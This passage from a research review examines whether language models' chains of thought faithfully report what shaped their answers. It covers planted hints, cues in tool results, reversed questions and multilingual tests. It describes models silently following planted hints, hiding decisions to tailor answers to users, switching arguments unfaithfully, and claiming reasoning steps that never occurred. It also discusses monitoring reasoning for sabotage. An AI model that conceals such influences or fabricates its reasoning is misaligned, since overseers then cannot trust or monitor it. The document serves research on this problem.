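METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this instability in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those (31%) right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer on the second run, a researcher would have counted all 16 as influenced by it. METR adds that Anthropic's follow-up research corrects for guessing as though every option were equally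 likely. But a model that has ruled out two of four options will pick the hinted option half the time if it is among the remaining two.

Suppose a hint changes the model's answer on 150 easy and 150 hard questions, and the model acknowledges the hint on 90 of each. If the model also picks the hinted option by chance on another 10 easy questions and 60 hard ones, the reported rates are 90 ÷ 160, or 56%, and 90 ÷ 210, or 43%. The rates differ by 13 points even though the model is equally faithful on both sets.

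Uncertainty may also have a real effect. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model had only a weak belief about the answer. Answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning came mostly from questions where the belief was strong. Harder questions could therefore make a model rely more on its reasoning while making that reasoning less faithful, and a study that measured only one of these changes would miss the other.

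Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, report a related pattern for mathematics and for multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. They first identify, for each step of the reasoning, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. Then they split the information that earlier steps provide about later ones and about the answer into two parts:

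D = D₁ + D₂,

where D₂ is the information that comes from the steps that logically support a conclusion and D₁ is any further information from the rest of the chain. The ratio D₁ ÷ D measures unfaithfulness. If earlier steps provide 10 bits of information and 3 of them come from outside the logical support, the score is 0.3.

Across both kinds of task, Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. Part of the link with uncertainty could come from the measure, because the information the extra steps add about an answer cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about it. The weak relation to correctness is a reason not to use accuracy as a proxy for difficulty when comparing two subjects.

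Young's data could help separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. All 12 models did better on MMLU than on GPQA, but the gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (92% against 89%) than for OLMo-3-7B (80% against 49%). If difficulty reduces acknowledgement, the two collections should give similar rates for the DeepSeek model and very different ones for OLMo. If the subjects are responsible, both models should show a gap. *Lie to Me* announces separate faithfulness rates for the two collections but gives only accuracy. Young has released the annotations, so other researchers could make the comparison.

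In the published totals, the more accurate models acknowledged hints more often. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the six most accurate models averaged 78% and the other six 60%. With the combined judge, the top six all scored above 91% and the others scored 81% or lower. Less accurate models may be less faithful, or they may switch answers by chance more often. Rerunning the questions with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how much chance contributes.

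### The type and wording of the hint

Young used the same six categories of hint as Chen and colleagues, and all of Young's hints pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives the acknowledgement rates according to Sonnet 4, with the lowest and highest rates among the 12 models.

| Hint | What the model reads | Influenced cases | Rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
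| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes in this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 24.2% | 78.4% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Grader | The grading key expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 96.4% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 42.5% | 98.1% |

The sixth type moved the hinted option to the top of the list without adding any text. It influenced only 186 answers, and Young did not have Sonnet 4 score it.

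A model's rate for one hint does not reliably predict its rate for another. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate of any model for the professor's opinion (24%) and the highest for the grading key (96%). Nine of the 12 models acknowledged consistency hints less often than any other type.

Young suggests that models find it harder to admit to social pressure than to rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to point out misconduct. The wording of the hints may be a simpler explanation. The unethical hint includes an instruction to use the information. The consistency hint includes an instruction to reason independently, along with a suggestion that the model may want to consider its earlier answer. A model that follows this advice will write its own argument, which Sonnet 4 does not count as an acknowledgement. The ranking of the hints also depends on the judge, since the combined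 judge found the lowest acknowledgement rate for metadata hints (60%).

An earlier evaluation by Anthropic produced a different ordering. According to METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a professor's opinion 60% of the time and a hint about grading 0% of the time. METR's copy of the grading hint is a few lines of code that accept only one answer, whereas Young's is a plain sentence about the grading key. The models and judges also differed, so wording may not explain the whole reversal. But METR found that the rates depended on details of how such hints were presented, which is a reason not to treat "grader hints" as a single condition.

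Whether the hint helps or harms may matter even more. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models show the same difference, tests that use only misleading hints will overstate how often a model mentions information that led it to a correct answer.

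The number of influenced cases also determines how much each type of hint counts in a model's total. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 89.9% when every case counts equally, but 74.6% when each of the five types of hint counts equally. GPT-OSS-120B falls from 84.9% to 65.1%, and from second place to fifth. Qwen3.5-27B's score hardly changes (68.3% and 69.5%), but its rank rises from seventh to third. Both averages use the same underlying rates, so anyone comparing models needs to state which average they use.

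Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in the answers given to the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress what they recognised while reasoning, but the prompt told every model to give its final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed this instruction could not mention the hint there. The result still shows that someone who sees only the answer cannot count on learning about the hint.

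### Where the cue arrives

All these tests put the hint in the user's message. Models that use tools also read emails, documents and stored notes, any of which could influence an answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, compared cues in the user's message with cues in these other sources, using 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without. Each prompt describes a scenario, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue reveals something about the user, such as whether they are liberal or conservative, or an expert or a novice.

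The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote into the transcript. It is either a summary that states the preference or raw material, such as an email chain or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. Gema and colleagues then calculate

hidden adoption = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that take the user's side and V is the share of those answers whose chain of thought states a decision to tailor the answer to the user. V is stricter than an acknowledgement rate, because a chain that mentions the user's politics once and then argues for that side does not count. If half of the answers follow the cue and V falls from 0.8 to 0.3, hidden adoption rises from 10% to 35%.

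All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, with differences in V ranging from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often for raw material than for summaries. Hidden adoption was higher for tool results in every model, and higher for raw material in 28 of 30 comparisons. A second judge from another company gave higher values of V for every model, but the main findings held.

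The comparison between routes is more convincing than the one between raw material and summaries, because both routes use the same cue text and differ only in where it appears and in the added tool call. Raw material differs from a summary in wording and format, and the models that rated the cues rated raw material as less clear.

Some answers must also match the user's side by coincidence, since each preference has only two sides. Overall F was between 0.43 and 0.58 in every condition, so many of the matches could be coincidences. If tool results influence a model less, more of its matching answers will be coincidental, and V will fall even if the model mentions every influence on its answers. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only scenarios in which the model did not take a side without the cue. This filter cannot remove every coincidence, because a model may take a side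 on one run and not on another.

Instructions did little to close the gap. Asking the model to say where relevant information came from narrowed the gap in seven of 15 models, but for the Qwen 3.5 models this was mostly because hidden adoption rose for hints in the user's message. Telling the model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. A score based on hints in user messages therefore probably overstates how faithful a model is when it works with tools.

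### Contradictions without planted hints

Planting a hint in a prompt gives researchers a known cause for a model's answer, but some hints, such as a claim to have stolen the answer key, are rare in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions. They asked whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X, with similar pairs for dates, places and other properties. In each pair, one correct answer is yes and the other is no.

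In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no. When the question reversed the two places, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the original question and 126 of 200 at the reversed one.

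Arcuschin and colleagues drew ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same form, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
3. The correct answer to the version with lower accuracy went against that lean.

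The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These are shares of all pairs, so they are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint in 61% of the cases it influenced. Young's results allow a fairer comparison. Hints influenced about 41% of DeepSeek-R1's runs, and the model failed to acknowledge about a quarter of those influences, so roughly one run in ten had an unacknowledged influence. That is still far more than 0.37%, although Arcuschin and colleagues set a demanding standard for calling a pair unfaithful.

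An inconsistent pair does not prove that either chain misreports how the model reached its answer. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and reasoning from a wrongly recalled fact can still be faithful. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts without changing its line of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues regard these changes as motivated because the model gives the correct value in one version and an incorrect one in the other. But they selected pairs whose two versions differed greatly in accuracy, so this pattern would be likely whatever its cause.

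Arcuschin and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did. Differences in recall cannot explain this. A consistent bias across a whole family of questions is also hard to attribute to separate memory lapses, and the researchers found traces of this bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causation.

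The rates also depend on which questions are counted. They ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% before Arcuschin and colleagues finished removing ambiguous pairs, and from 0.04% to 13.5% afterwards. A model can also look more faithful by leaving the hardest cases unanswered, which partly explains Claude 3.7 Sonnet's very low rate. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, it gave at least one undecided response on 27% of questions, compared with 6.5% when the limit was 64,000. The higher limit produced slightly more unfaithful pairs, and for about 80% of these, the model had sometimes declined to answer under the lower limit.

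Arcuschin and colleagues also examined answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They kept only correct answers and looked for plainly illogical steps that mattered to the argument and that the model did not acknowledge. In one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

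In each of three pairs of models from the same developer, the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts. When the researchers regenerated answers to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% in general, so shortcuts seem to be more likely on particular problems. When asked in a new conversation, the strongest models could recognise that the bad steps were illogical. This does not prove that they had a better, hidden reason at the time, because a model can make a mistake that it would recognise later. The claim to have carried out an examination that never appears in the text is stronger evidence, because it misdescribes the work.

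Planted hints can show that a known influence changed an answer and went unreported, but not how often such influences occur in ordinary use. Reversed questions show that misleading reasoning also arises without a planted cue, and researchers can measure how often it does for those question forms. However, reversed questions seldom identify the cause, and they work only where two questions have logically opposite answers. Arcuschin and colleagues note that their prompts do not come from real users, and that the method would be harder to apply to matters of judgement, where several arguments may be valid. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real requests and some way to learn what influenced each answer.

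### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR uses a weaker standard, which is that the chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention that hint in its reasoning. But if it can only work out what to do by writing out several steps, those steps should appear in some form. METR expects many dangerous behaviours, such as planning sabotage, to be complex enough to require such steps.

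METR tested the argument on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It assembled 199 difficult math problems with whole-number answers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, so a model that answered correctly after seeing a clue had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

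METR estimated, for each clue, the probability that the model would identify the answer without written reasoning. It called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and said the clue required reasoning if it was 1% or less. The three hints METR copied from Anthropic's evaluation were trivial for every model.

The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR's relaxed definition also accepts a chain that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed to meet this definition. But a chain could meet it even if the model claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream. The result is therefore good evidence that the necessary steps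 appear in the text, but weaker evidence that the model truthfully reports where they came from.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It still caught 99% when the clue was trivial. However, the runs that used a clue came from problems the first model could not solve, and the rest came from problems it could, so o3 may partly have been detecting failed attempts. False alarms would also matter where misuse is rare, because if one run in a hundred used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

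To get enough cases, METR used a prompt that pressed the models to use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made the models mention clues more often than they otherwise would. The evidence therefore covers three models that were told to use a clue, on mathematics problems beyond their ability, when they had to work through the clue in writing to understand it.

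METR's high scores do not cover behaviour that takes little thought. METR's examples are telling users what they want to hear, letting a protected characteristic affect the reading of a CV, and behaving slightly differently during a test. Following the professor's opinion or the other plain hints in Young's study also takes little thought, so the low acknowledgement rates for those hints do not contradict METR's scores.

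The models in Gema and colleagues' study had to infer a preference from raw emails or browsing history, and they stated their decision to tailor the answer less often. This seems harder to reconcile with METR's argument, but inferring the preference probably took no written steps. When 11 of the 15 models rated the material on its own, each identified the right side more than 80% of the time and found the material clear on average. The study also looked for a stated decision, which a model can omit even when its other reasoning is visible.

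A cue can thus require some inference and still be easy enough for a model to use without writing out that inference. The tasks that require written reasoning also change as models improve. In 2023, larger models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller models did for the same sums. METR expects that models may eventually handle even its complex tasks without a chain of thought, so researchers would have to retest which tasks still require one for each new model.

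## Different languages

A model can receive a question in Swahili, reason in English and answer in Swahili. A faithfulness score for Swahili therefore needs labels for both the language of the question and the language of the chain of thought. If the reasoning is in English, a test that cuts or corrupts it measures how the model uses English text, which users who read only Swahili cannot check.

### Why models reason in English

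Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. They gave six open-weight reasoning models 370 mathematics and science questions in each of 11 languages and told the models which language to reason in. One of them, R1-Qwen-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger DeepSeek-R1. It followed the instruction on 94% of the questions from MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems, but on harder questions the rate fell to 46% for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 42% for GPQA.

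When told to reason in French about AIME problems, the model reasoned in English at least 96% of the time for every question language except Swahili, where the figure was 70%. When told to reason in Japanese about Japanese questions, it used Chinese for 80% of them and Japanese for 9%. But when told to reason in Russian, it did so at least 80% of the time.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which is mostly in English and Chinese. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns a model for Greek, cites findings that English reasoning has given more accurate answers than native-language reasoning on multilingual mathematics, and that multilingual models appear to compute in an internal representation that resembles English. Training a model to give right answers also does not by itself keep its reasoning in the user's language. DeepSeek-R1 began mixing languages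 during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Its developers added a reward for staying in the prompt's language and accepted a small loss of performance.

Qi and colleagues forced the model to reason in a target language by inserting a sentence directly after the marker that starts the chain of thought. The sentence was in the target language and stated that the model would think in that language. The model then continued from there. The table gives the results for R1-Qwen-32B, averaged over the 11 languages.

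| Questions | Requested language used, instruction only | Requested language used, with opening sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46% | 98% | 26% | 17% |
| GPQA | 42% | 97% | 40% | 33% |
| MGSM | 94% | 99% | 70% | 72% |

Forcing the language lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons (six models on three sets of questions). The only exception was the small gain on MGSM. The averages include English, where the opening sentence should make little difference, so the typical loss in the other languages is probably larger. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on as few as 100 worked solutions in a language. This made it use that language more often, but accuracy still fell.

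Researchers who test faithfulness in Swahili therefore have to choose whether to force the model to reason in Swahili. If they don't, they measure what most users will get, which is often English reasoning. If they do, a Swahili speaker can read the reasoning, but the model makes more mistakes and few users will encounter that setting.

### Cut and corrupted reasoning in 11 languages

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) forced the language in the same way and then altered the reasoning. They tested eight open-weight models, six trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The figures by language come from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

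They first measured language compliance, the share of sentences in the reasoning that are in the intended language. On MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU exam questions, no model exceeded 20% compliance in Bengali or Yoruba when given only an instruction. Adding the opening sentence raised R1-Qwen-32B's compliance in Yoruba from 20% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 28% to 25%. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 26% to 8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

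Zhao and colleagues also swapped chains of thought between languages. With its own chains, the 14-billion-parameter model R1-Qwen-14B solved 88% of the MGSM problems in Chinese and 28% in Telugu. With the Telugu chains, its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell to 40%, and with the Chinese chains, its accuracy on the Telugu problems rose to 87%. The answers clearly depended on the reasoning in both languages. They also depended somewhat on the language of the question, since Swahili chains led to 33% accuracy on English questions and 26% on Swahili ones. Translating the Swahili and Telugu chains into English usually raised accuracy. The low accuracy in those languages therefore seems to come partly from how the model processes the text, although the translation program may also have repaired some of the reasoning.

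Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness on MGSM by altering the forced-language chains in two ways. They either removed one of three equal parts of each chain or changed a number in its last sentence. After changing the number, they also counted how often the model's answer matched the wrong number. The table shows R1-Qwen-32B's results for seven of the 11 languages.

| Language | Accuracy before | Points lost when the last third is cut | Points lost after a wrong number | Answers matching the wrong number |
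|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 26 | 16 | 12% |
| German | 90% | 30 | 57 | 43% |
| Spanish | 90% | 35 | 60 | 51% |
| Chinese | 87% | 14 | 64 | 59% |
| Thai | 90% | 22 | 67 | 61% |
| Bengali | 83% | 20 | 56 | 56% |
| Swahili | 49% | 20 | 33 | 60% |

In the ten languages other than English, this model's answer matched the wrong number in 40% to 61% of cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning outside English and that English consistently has lower matching rates. The second claim goes too far, because English alone had the lowest rate in only two of the eight models, R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Qwen-14B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had its lowest rate in Chinese (7%, against 24% in English), and the smallest model matched the wrong number far less often in Thai (16%) than in English (46%).

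Even R1-Qwen-32B may have used its English reasoning, despite the 12% figure, because the earlier steps still held the correct calculation. A model that goes back to those steps and overrides the last line is using its reasoning, perhaps more thoroughly than one that copies the final number. Cutting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy more in English than in Chinese, Thai, Bengali or Swahili, which supports this reading. The evidence that this model relies less on its reasoning in English therefore comes from one kind of alteration, made where copying is easiest.

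The two Qwen3 models behaved differently. Their answers matched the wrong number in 2% to 20% of cases, yet they lost between 39 and 77 points when the last third was missing. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the problems in training. But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the missing third should then have affected the answers as little as the wrong number did.

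The drops in Swahili and Telugu are hard to interpret because the models answered so few of those questions correctly before the alteration. In Swahili, R1-Qwen-14B started at 25% accuracy and lost 20 points after the wrong number was introduced. In English it started at 84% and lost 22 points. These losses are almost equal in points, but they amount to about 80% of the correct answers in Swahili and 26% in English. Relative losses are imprecise when initial accuracy is very low. The 7-billion-parameter model solved only 5% of the Swahili problems, or about 12 of 250. A fall in accuracy also misses every case in which the alteration changes one wrong answer into another. The matching rate includes these cases because it counts all answers. For R1-Qwen-14B, it was 59% in Swahili and 26% in English.

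The language labels are also inexact. Even with the opening sentence, only 47% of the sentences in R1-Qwen-32B's German chains for MGSM were in German. For the smaller Qwen3 model the figure was 3%, so its German result is almost no evidence about reasoning in German. Comparisons like this should report language compliance for the same chains that the researchers altered.

### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

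Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, asked whether reliance changes with a language's resource level. They measured resource level by the number of tokens in CulturaX, a large collection of web text, because the developers of the models they used do not disclose the training data. The questions come from MMMLU and are the same in every language. They cover four subjects that mainly require knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts) and four that mainly require reasoning (formal logic and three kinds of mathematics). In the table, a valid output contains both a chain of thought and an answer in the required format, and accuracy covers valid outputs only.

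| Language | Tokens in CulturaX (approximate) | Valid outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 97% | 67% |
| Spanish | 370 billion | 97% | 60% |
| Chinese | 230 billion | 96% | 59% |
| Japanese | 110 billion | 94% | 49% |
| Arabic | 69 billion | 92% | 50% |
| Bengali | 9.5 billion | 77% | 44% |
| Swahili | 31 million | 60% | 42% |
| Yoruba | 43,000 | 35% | 31% |

Resck and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They altered each chain of thought in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing the whole text with dots, replacing one word with its opposite, and paraphrasing the first three quarters before letting the model finish. They treat the paraphrases as a form of corruption because the text changed so much.

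If z is the probability of the model's original answer before the change and z′ the probability afterwards, their main measure is

reliance = log z − log z′.

A fall from 98% to 49% therefore scores the same as a fall from 40% to 20%. This matters because models have lower confidence in their answers in lower-resource languages, which leaves less room for an absolute fall. Resck and colleagues call the measure faithfulness, but it shows only whether the answer depends on the text.

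They averaged the measure for each combination of model, subject and language, and fitted

average reliance = model effect + subject effect + β × resource level + error,

where resource level is the base-10 logarithm of the token count. The slope β is the change in reliance for a tenfold increase in text. They estimated it separately for knowledge questions and reasoning questions.

Thousands of outputs went into these averages, but resource level takes only eight values, one for each language, so an ordinary significance test could greatly overstate the evidence. Resck and colleagues therefore reassigned the eight resource levels to the eight languages in all 8! = 40,320 possible orders and calculated the slope each time. The p-value is the share of orderings that give a slope at least as extreme as the real one.

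| Change to the reasoning | Slope, knowledge questions | Slope, reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first third kept | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Dots instead of text | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

For knowledge questions, reliance on the chain of thought rose significantly as resource level fell under every change except keeping only the first third. For reasoning questions, it did not rise significantly under any change, and it fell in lower-resource languages when only the first third remained. The slope of reliance against resource level was lower for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions in all four rows, and the difference was significant in three.

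Resck and colleagues explain the difference with their Reliance Hypothesis, that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. In English, a model may recall a medical fact and keep its answer even if someone reverses a word in its reasoning. In Yoruba, where it can recall less, it follows the altered text. A model has to work out a mathematics problem in any language, so resource level should matter less for mathematics.

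On knowledge questions, altering a word lowered the probability of the original answer by more than about 1% of its value in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. The answer itself usually stayed the same. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

With such a low threshold, more answers count as moved in languages where the model is less certain. If altering a word always halved the odds of the original answer, an answer at 99.9% would fall to 99.8% and not count as moved, while an answer at 95% would fall to about 90% and count. In Yoruba, 37% of answers started at 99% or lower, compared with 7% in English. The gap between 4% and 35% may therefore exaggerate how much more often the reasoning determines the answer in Yoruba than in English.

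Comparing the same questions in both languages does not depend on the threshold. Among the knowledge questions that a model answered validly in both English and Yoruba, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. These counts support the hypothesis better than the headline percentages do, because the reasoning questions control for anything that makes Yoruba answers less stable in general.

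### Confidence and Simpson's paradox

If a lack of knowledge drives reliance, reliance should tend to be higher when a model is less confident in its answer. On knowledge questions with one altered word, average confidence and average reliance had a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages. Within a single language, however, the correlation was about zero (−0.01 on average). This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears or reverses within them.

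Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on a whole language, such as a general shortage of knowledge, would produce this result. But their hypothesis is about whether a model can recall the particular fact in a question, which also varies within a language. Even in English, a model can recall some medical facts and not others, and its answers should depend more on its reasoning when it can't recall the fact. The missing correlation is therefore some evidence against the hypothesis, unless confidence is a poor measure of recall.

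Confidence is probably a poor measure here, because Resck and colleagues recorded it after the model had written its reasoning. By then, confidence may be equally high whether the model recalled the answer or reached it through the reasoning, and the median probability was 1.00 to two decimal places. A better test would have the model answer each question without reasoning, then check whether the questions it gets wrong are the ones where its answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern across English question sets, where reliance on the reasoning was mostly higher when accuracy without it was lower.

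Confidence alone also cannot explain why the trend appears for only one of the two types of question, because confidence in the final answer rises with resource level at almost the same rate for knowledge and reasoning questions. Resck and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish the mechanism.

### How firm the difference is

The gap between knowledge and reasoning questions survived four added controls: the individual question, the length of the chain, the similarity between the altered and original text, and the model's confidence. It stayed significant under all of them for the altered-word test. It kept its sign but lost significance when Resck and colleagues

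- used only alterations that really replaced a single word (a gap of −0.08 instead of −0.17);
- dropped combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 valid outputs (−0.04);
- dropped Aya and Llama, which produced few valid outputs in Yoruba (−0.06).

The restriction to single words matters because another language model made the alterations and did not always follow instructions. It replaced a single word in 67% of English chains but in only about half of those in Bengali and Swahili. In Swahili, at least a tenth of the altered texts were very different from the original. Larger edits would probably change more answers.

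Aya also has a disproportionate effect on the result. It shows the largest difference between the two kinds of question, but it gave valid outputs for only 4% of Yoruba questions (roughly 54 of 1,347), or about seven for each of the eight subjects. The regression gives each subject's Yoruba average the same weight as an English average based on a hundred or more outputs. Qwen gave the most valid outputs in Yoruba (69%) and shows the smallest difference. For Qwen, the main measure of reliance had almost no relation to resource level on knowledge questions.

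Replacing the chain with dots avoids the editing problem, and with this method the gap was significant in 19 of 21 specifications. On one measure of reliance, the share of answers that change, though, nearly the whole gap came from reasoning questions, where dots changed fewer answers in lower-resource languages. The slope for knowledge questions, which the hypothesis emphasises, was close to zero (−0.002). The contrast between the two kinds of question is therefore better supported than the claim that reliance on the chain rises for knowledge questions as resource level falls. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in resource level, so much of the evidence for either claim depends on these two languages.

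### Outputs that never arrived

Resck and colleagues could alter a chain of thought only when the model had produced one along with an answer, which happened in 35% of attempts in Yoruba. The other 65% might have behaved differently. If v is the share of attempts that produced both a chain of thought and an answer, and q is the rate of the measured behavior among them, then the rate among all attempts lies between v·q and v·q + (1 − v). The lower bound assumes that none of the missing cases would have shown the behavior, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have.

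For Yoruba, with v = 0.35 and q = 0.35, the range runs from 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% to 12% + 65% = 77%. For English, with v = 0.97 and q = 0.04, it runs from 4% to 7%. These ranges are illustrative, because v, the share of valid outputs, covers all eight subjects, while q covers only knowledge questions.

On these figures, missing outputs alone could not reverse the order of English and Yoruba, since the lowest value for Yoruba is above the highest for English. But they could easily hide or create a difference between knowledge and reasoning questions within Yoruba, because a range 65 points wide leaves room for almost any difference. Resck and colleagues' strongest claim is about that difference, and it depends on the assumption that missing outputs resemble the valid ones. This is doubtful because most of the missing outputs come from two of the four models.

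Hint tests have the same problem, which can go unnoticed whether researchers discard the affected attempts or keep them. A researcher who discards attempts without readable reasoning assumes that they would have had the same acknowledgement rate as the rest. One who counts an empty chain as a failure to mention the hint, as happened in some of Zaman and Srivastava's data, assumes a rate of zero. If researchers reported the number of missing outputs in each language, readers could calculate the range of possible acknowledgement rates.

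A missing chain is a failure for someone overseeing a model because it leaves nothing to monitor. This happened on most Yoruba questions. Out of 100, these models gave about 35 usable responses, of which about 11 were correct. Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in lower-resource languages because models rely most on their reasoning there. That could be true of the chains that exist.

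### Persian and English prompts

A study of Persian reached a different conclusion from the reliance tests, using a different kind of measure. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks*, Yazdani, España-Bonet and colleagues (2026) had six models classify 15 sets of Persian texts by topic, sentiment, emotion or tone. Only the instructions switched between English and Persian. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether each chain of thought logically supported the model's answer.

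Most scores were between 91% and 100% with English prompts and between 88% and 100% with Persian ones, but one English score was 56%. Yazdani and colleagues conclude that prompt language has a limited effect compared with the dataset and model type. Language also had little effect on the scores from a second judge, Olmo-3-32B, but these scores reversed the order of the two smallest models under Persian prompts.

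Neither judge could see whether the model had used its reasoning to choose the label. A model may pick a label first and then write a coherent argument for it, and a judge that looks for support will accept the argument. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the score is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the fact can convince such a judge.

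The scores were also too close to 100% to be very informative. On one dataset, Persian prompts raised the accuracy of the model gpt-oss-20b by 51 points, so the prompt language can greatly change a model's answers. Yet the scores hardly changed across most such comparisons. This may mean that the reasoning is equally faithful in both languages, or only that models nearly always write something consistent with their answer.

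Yazdani and colleagues compared the judge with the first author's labels on samples of 100 chains from one emotion dataset. They call the agreement fair in one part of the paper and moderate in another. The first author read the same text as the judge, and neither could see what produced the answer.

### Whether English-only tests overstate faithfulness

English-only tests probably understate how much small models rely on their reasoning when they answer knowledge questions in languages with little training text. The best evidence for this is the comparison of identical questions in English and Yoruba, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for reasoning questions. Resck and colleagues found no general rise in reliance outside English on these questions, and their test that kept only the first third of the chain suggested lower reliance,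 so English results could overstate it.

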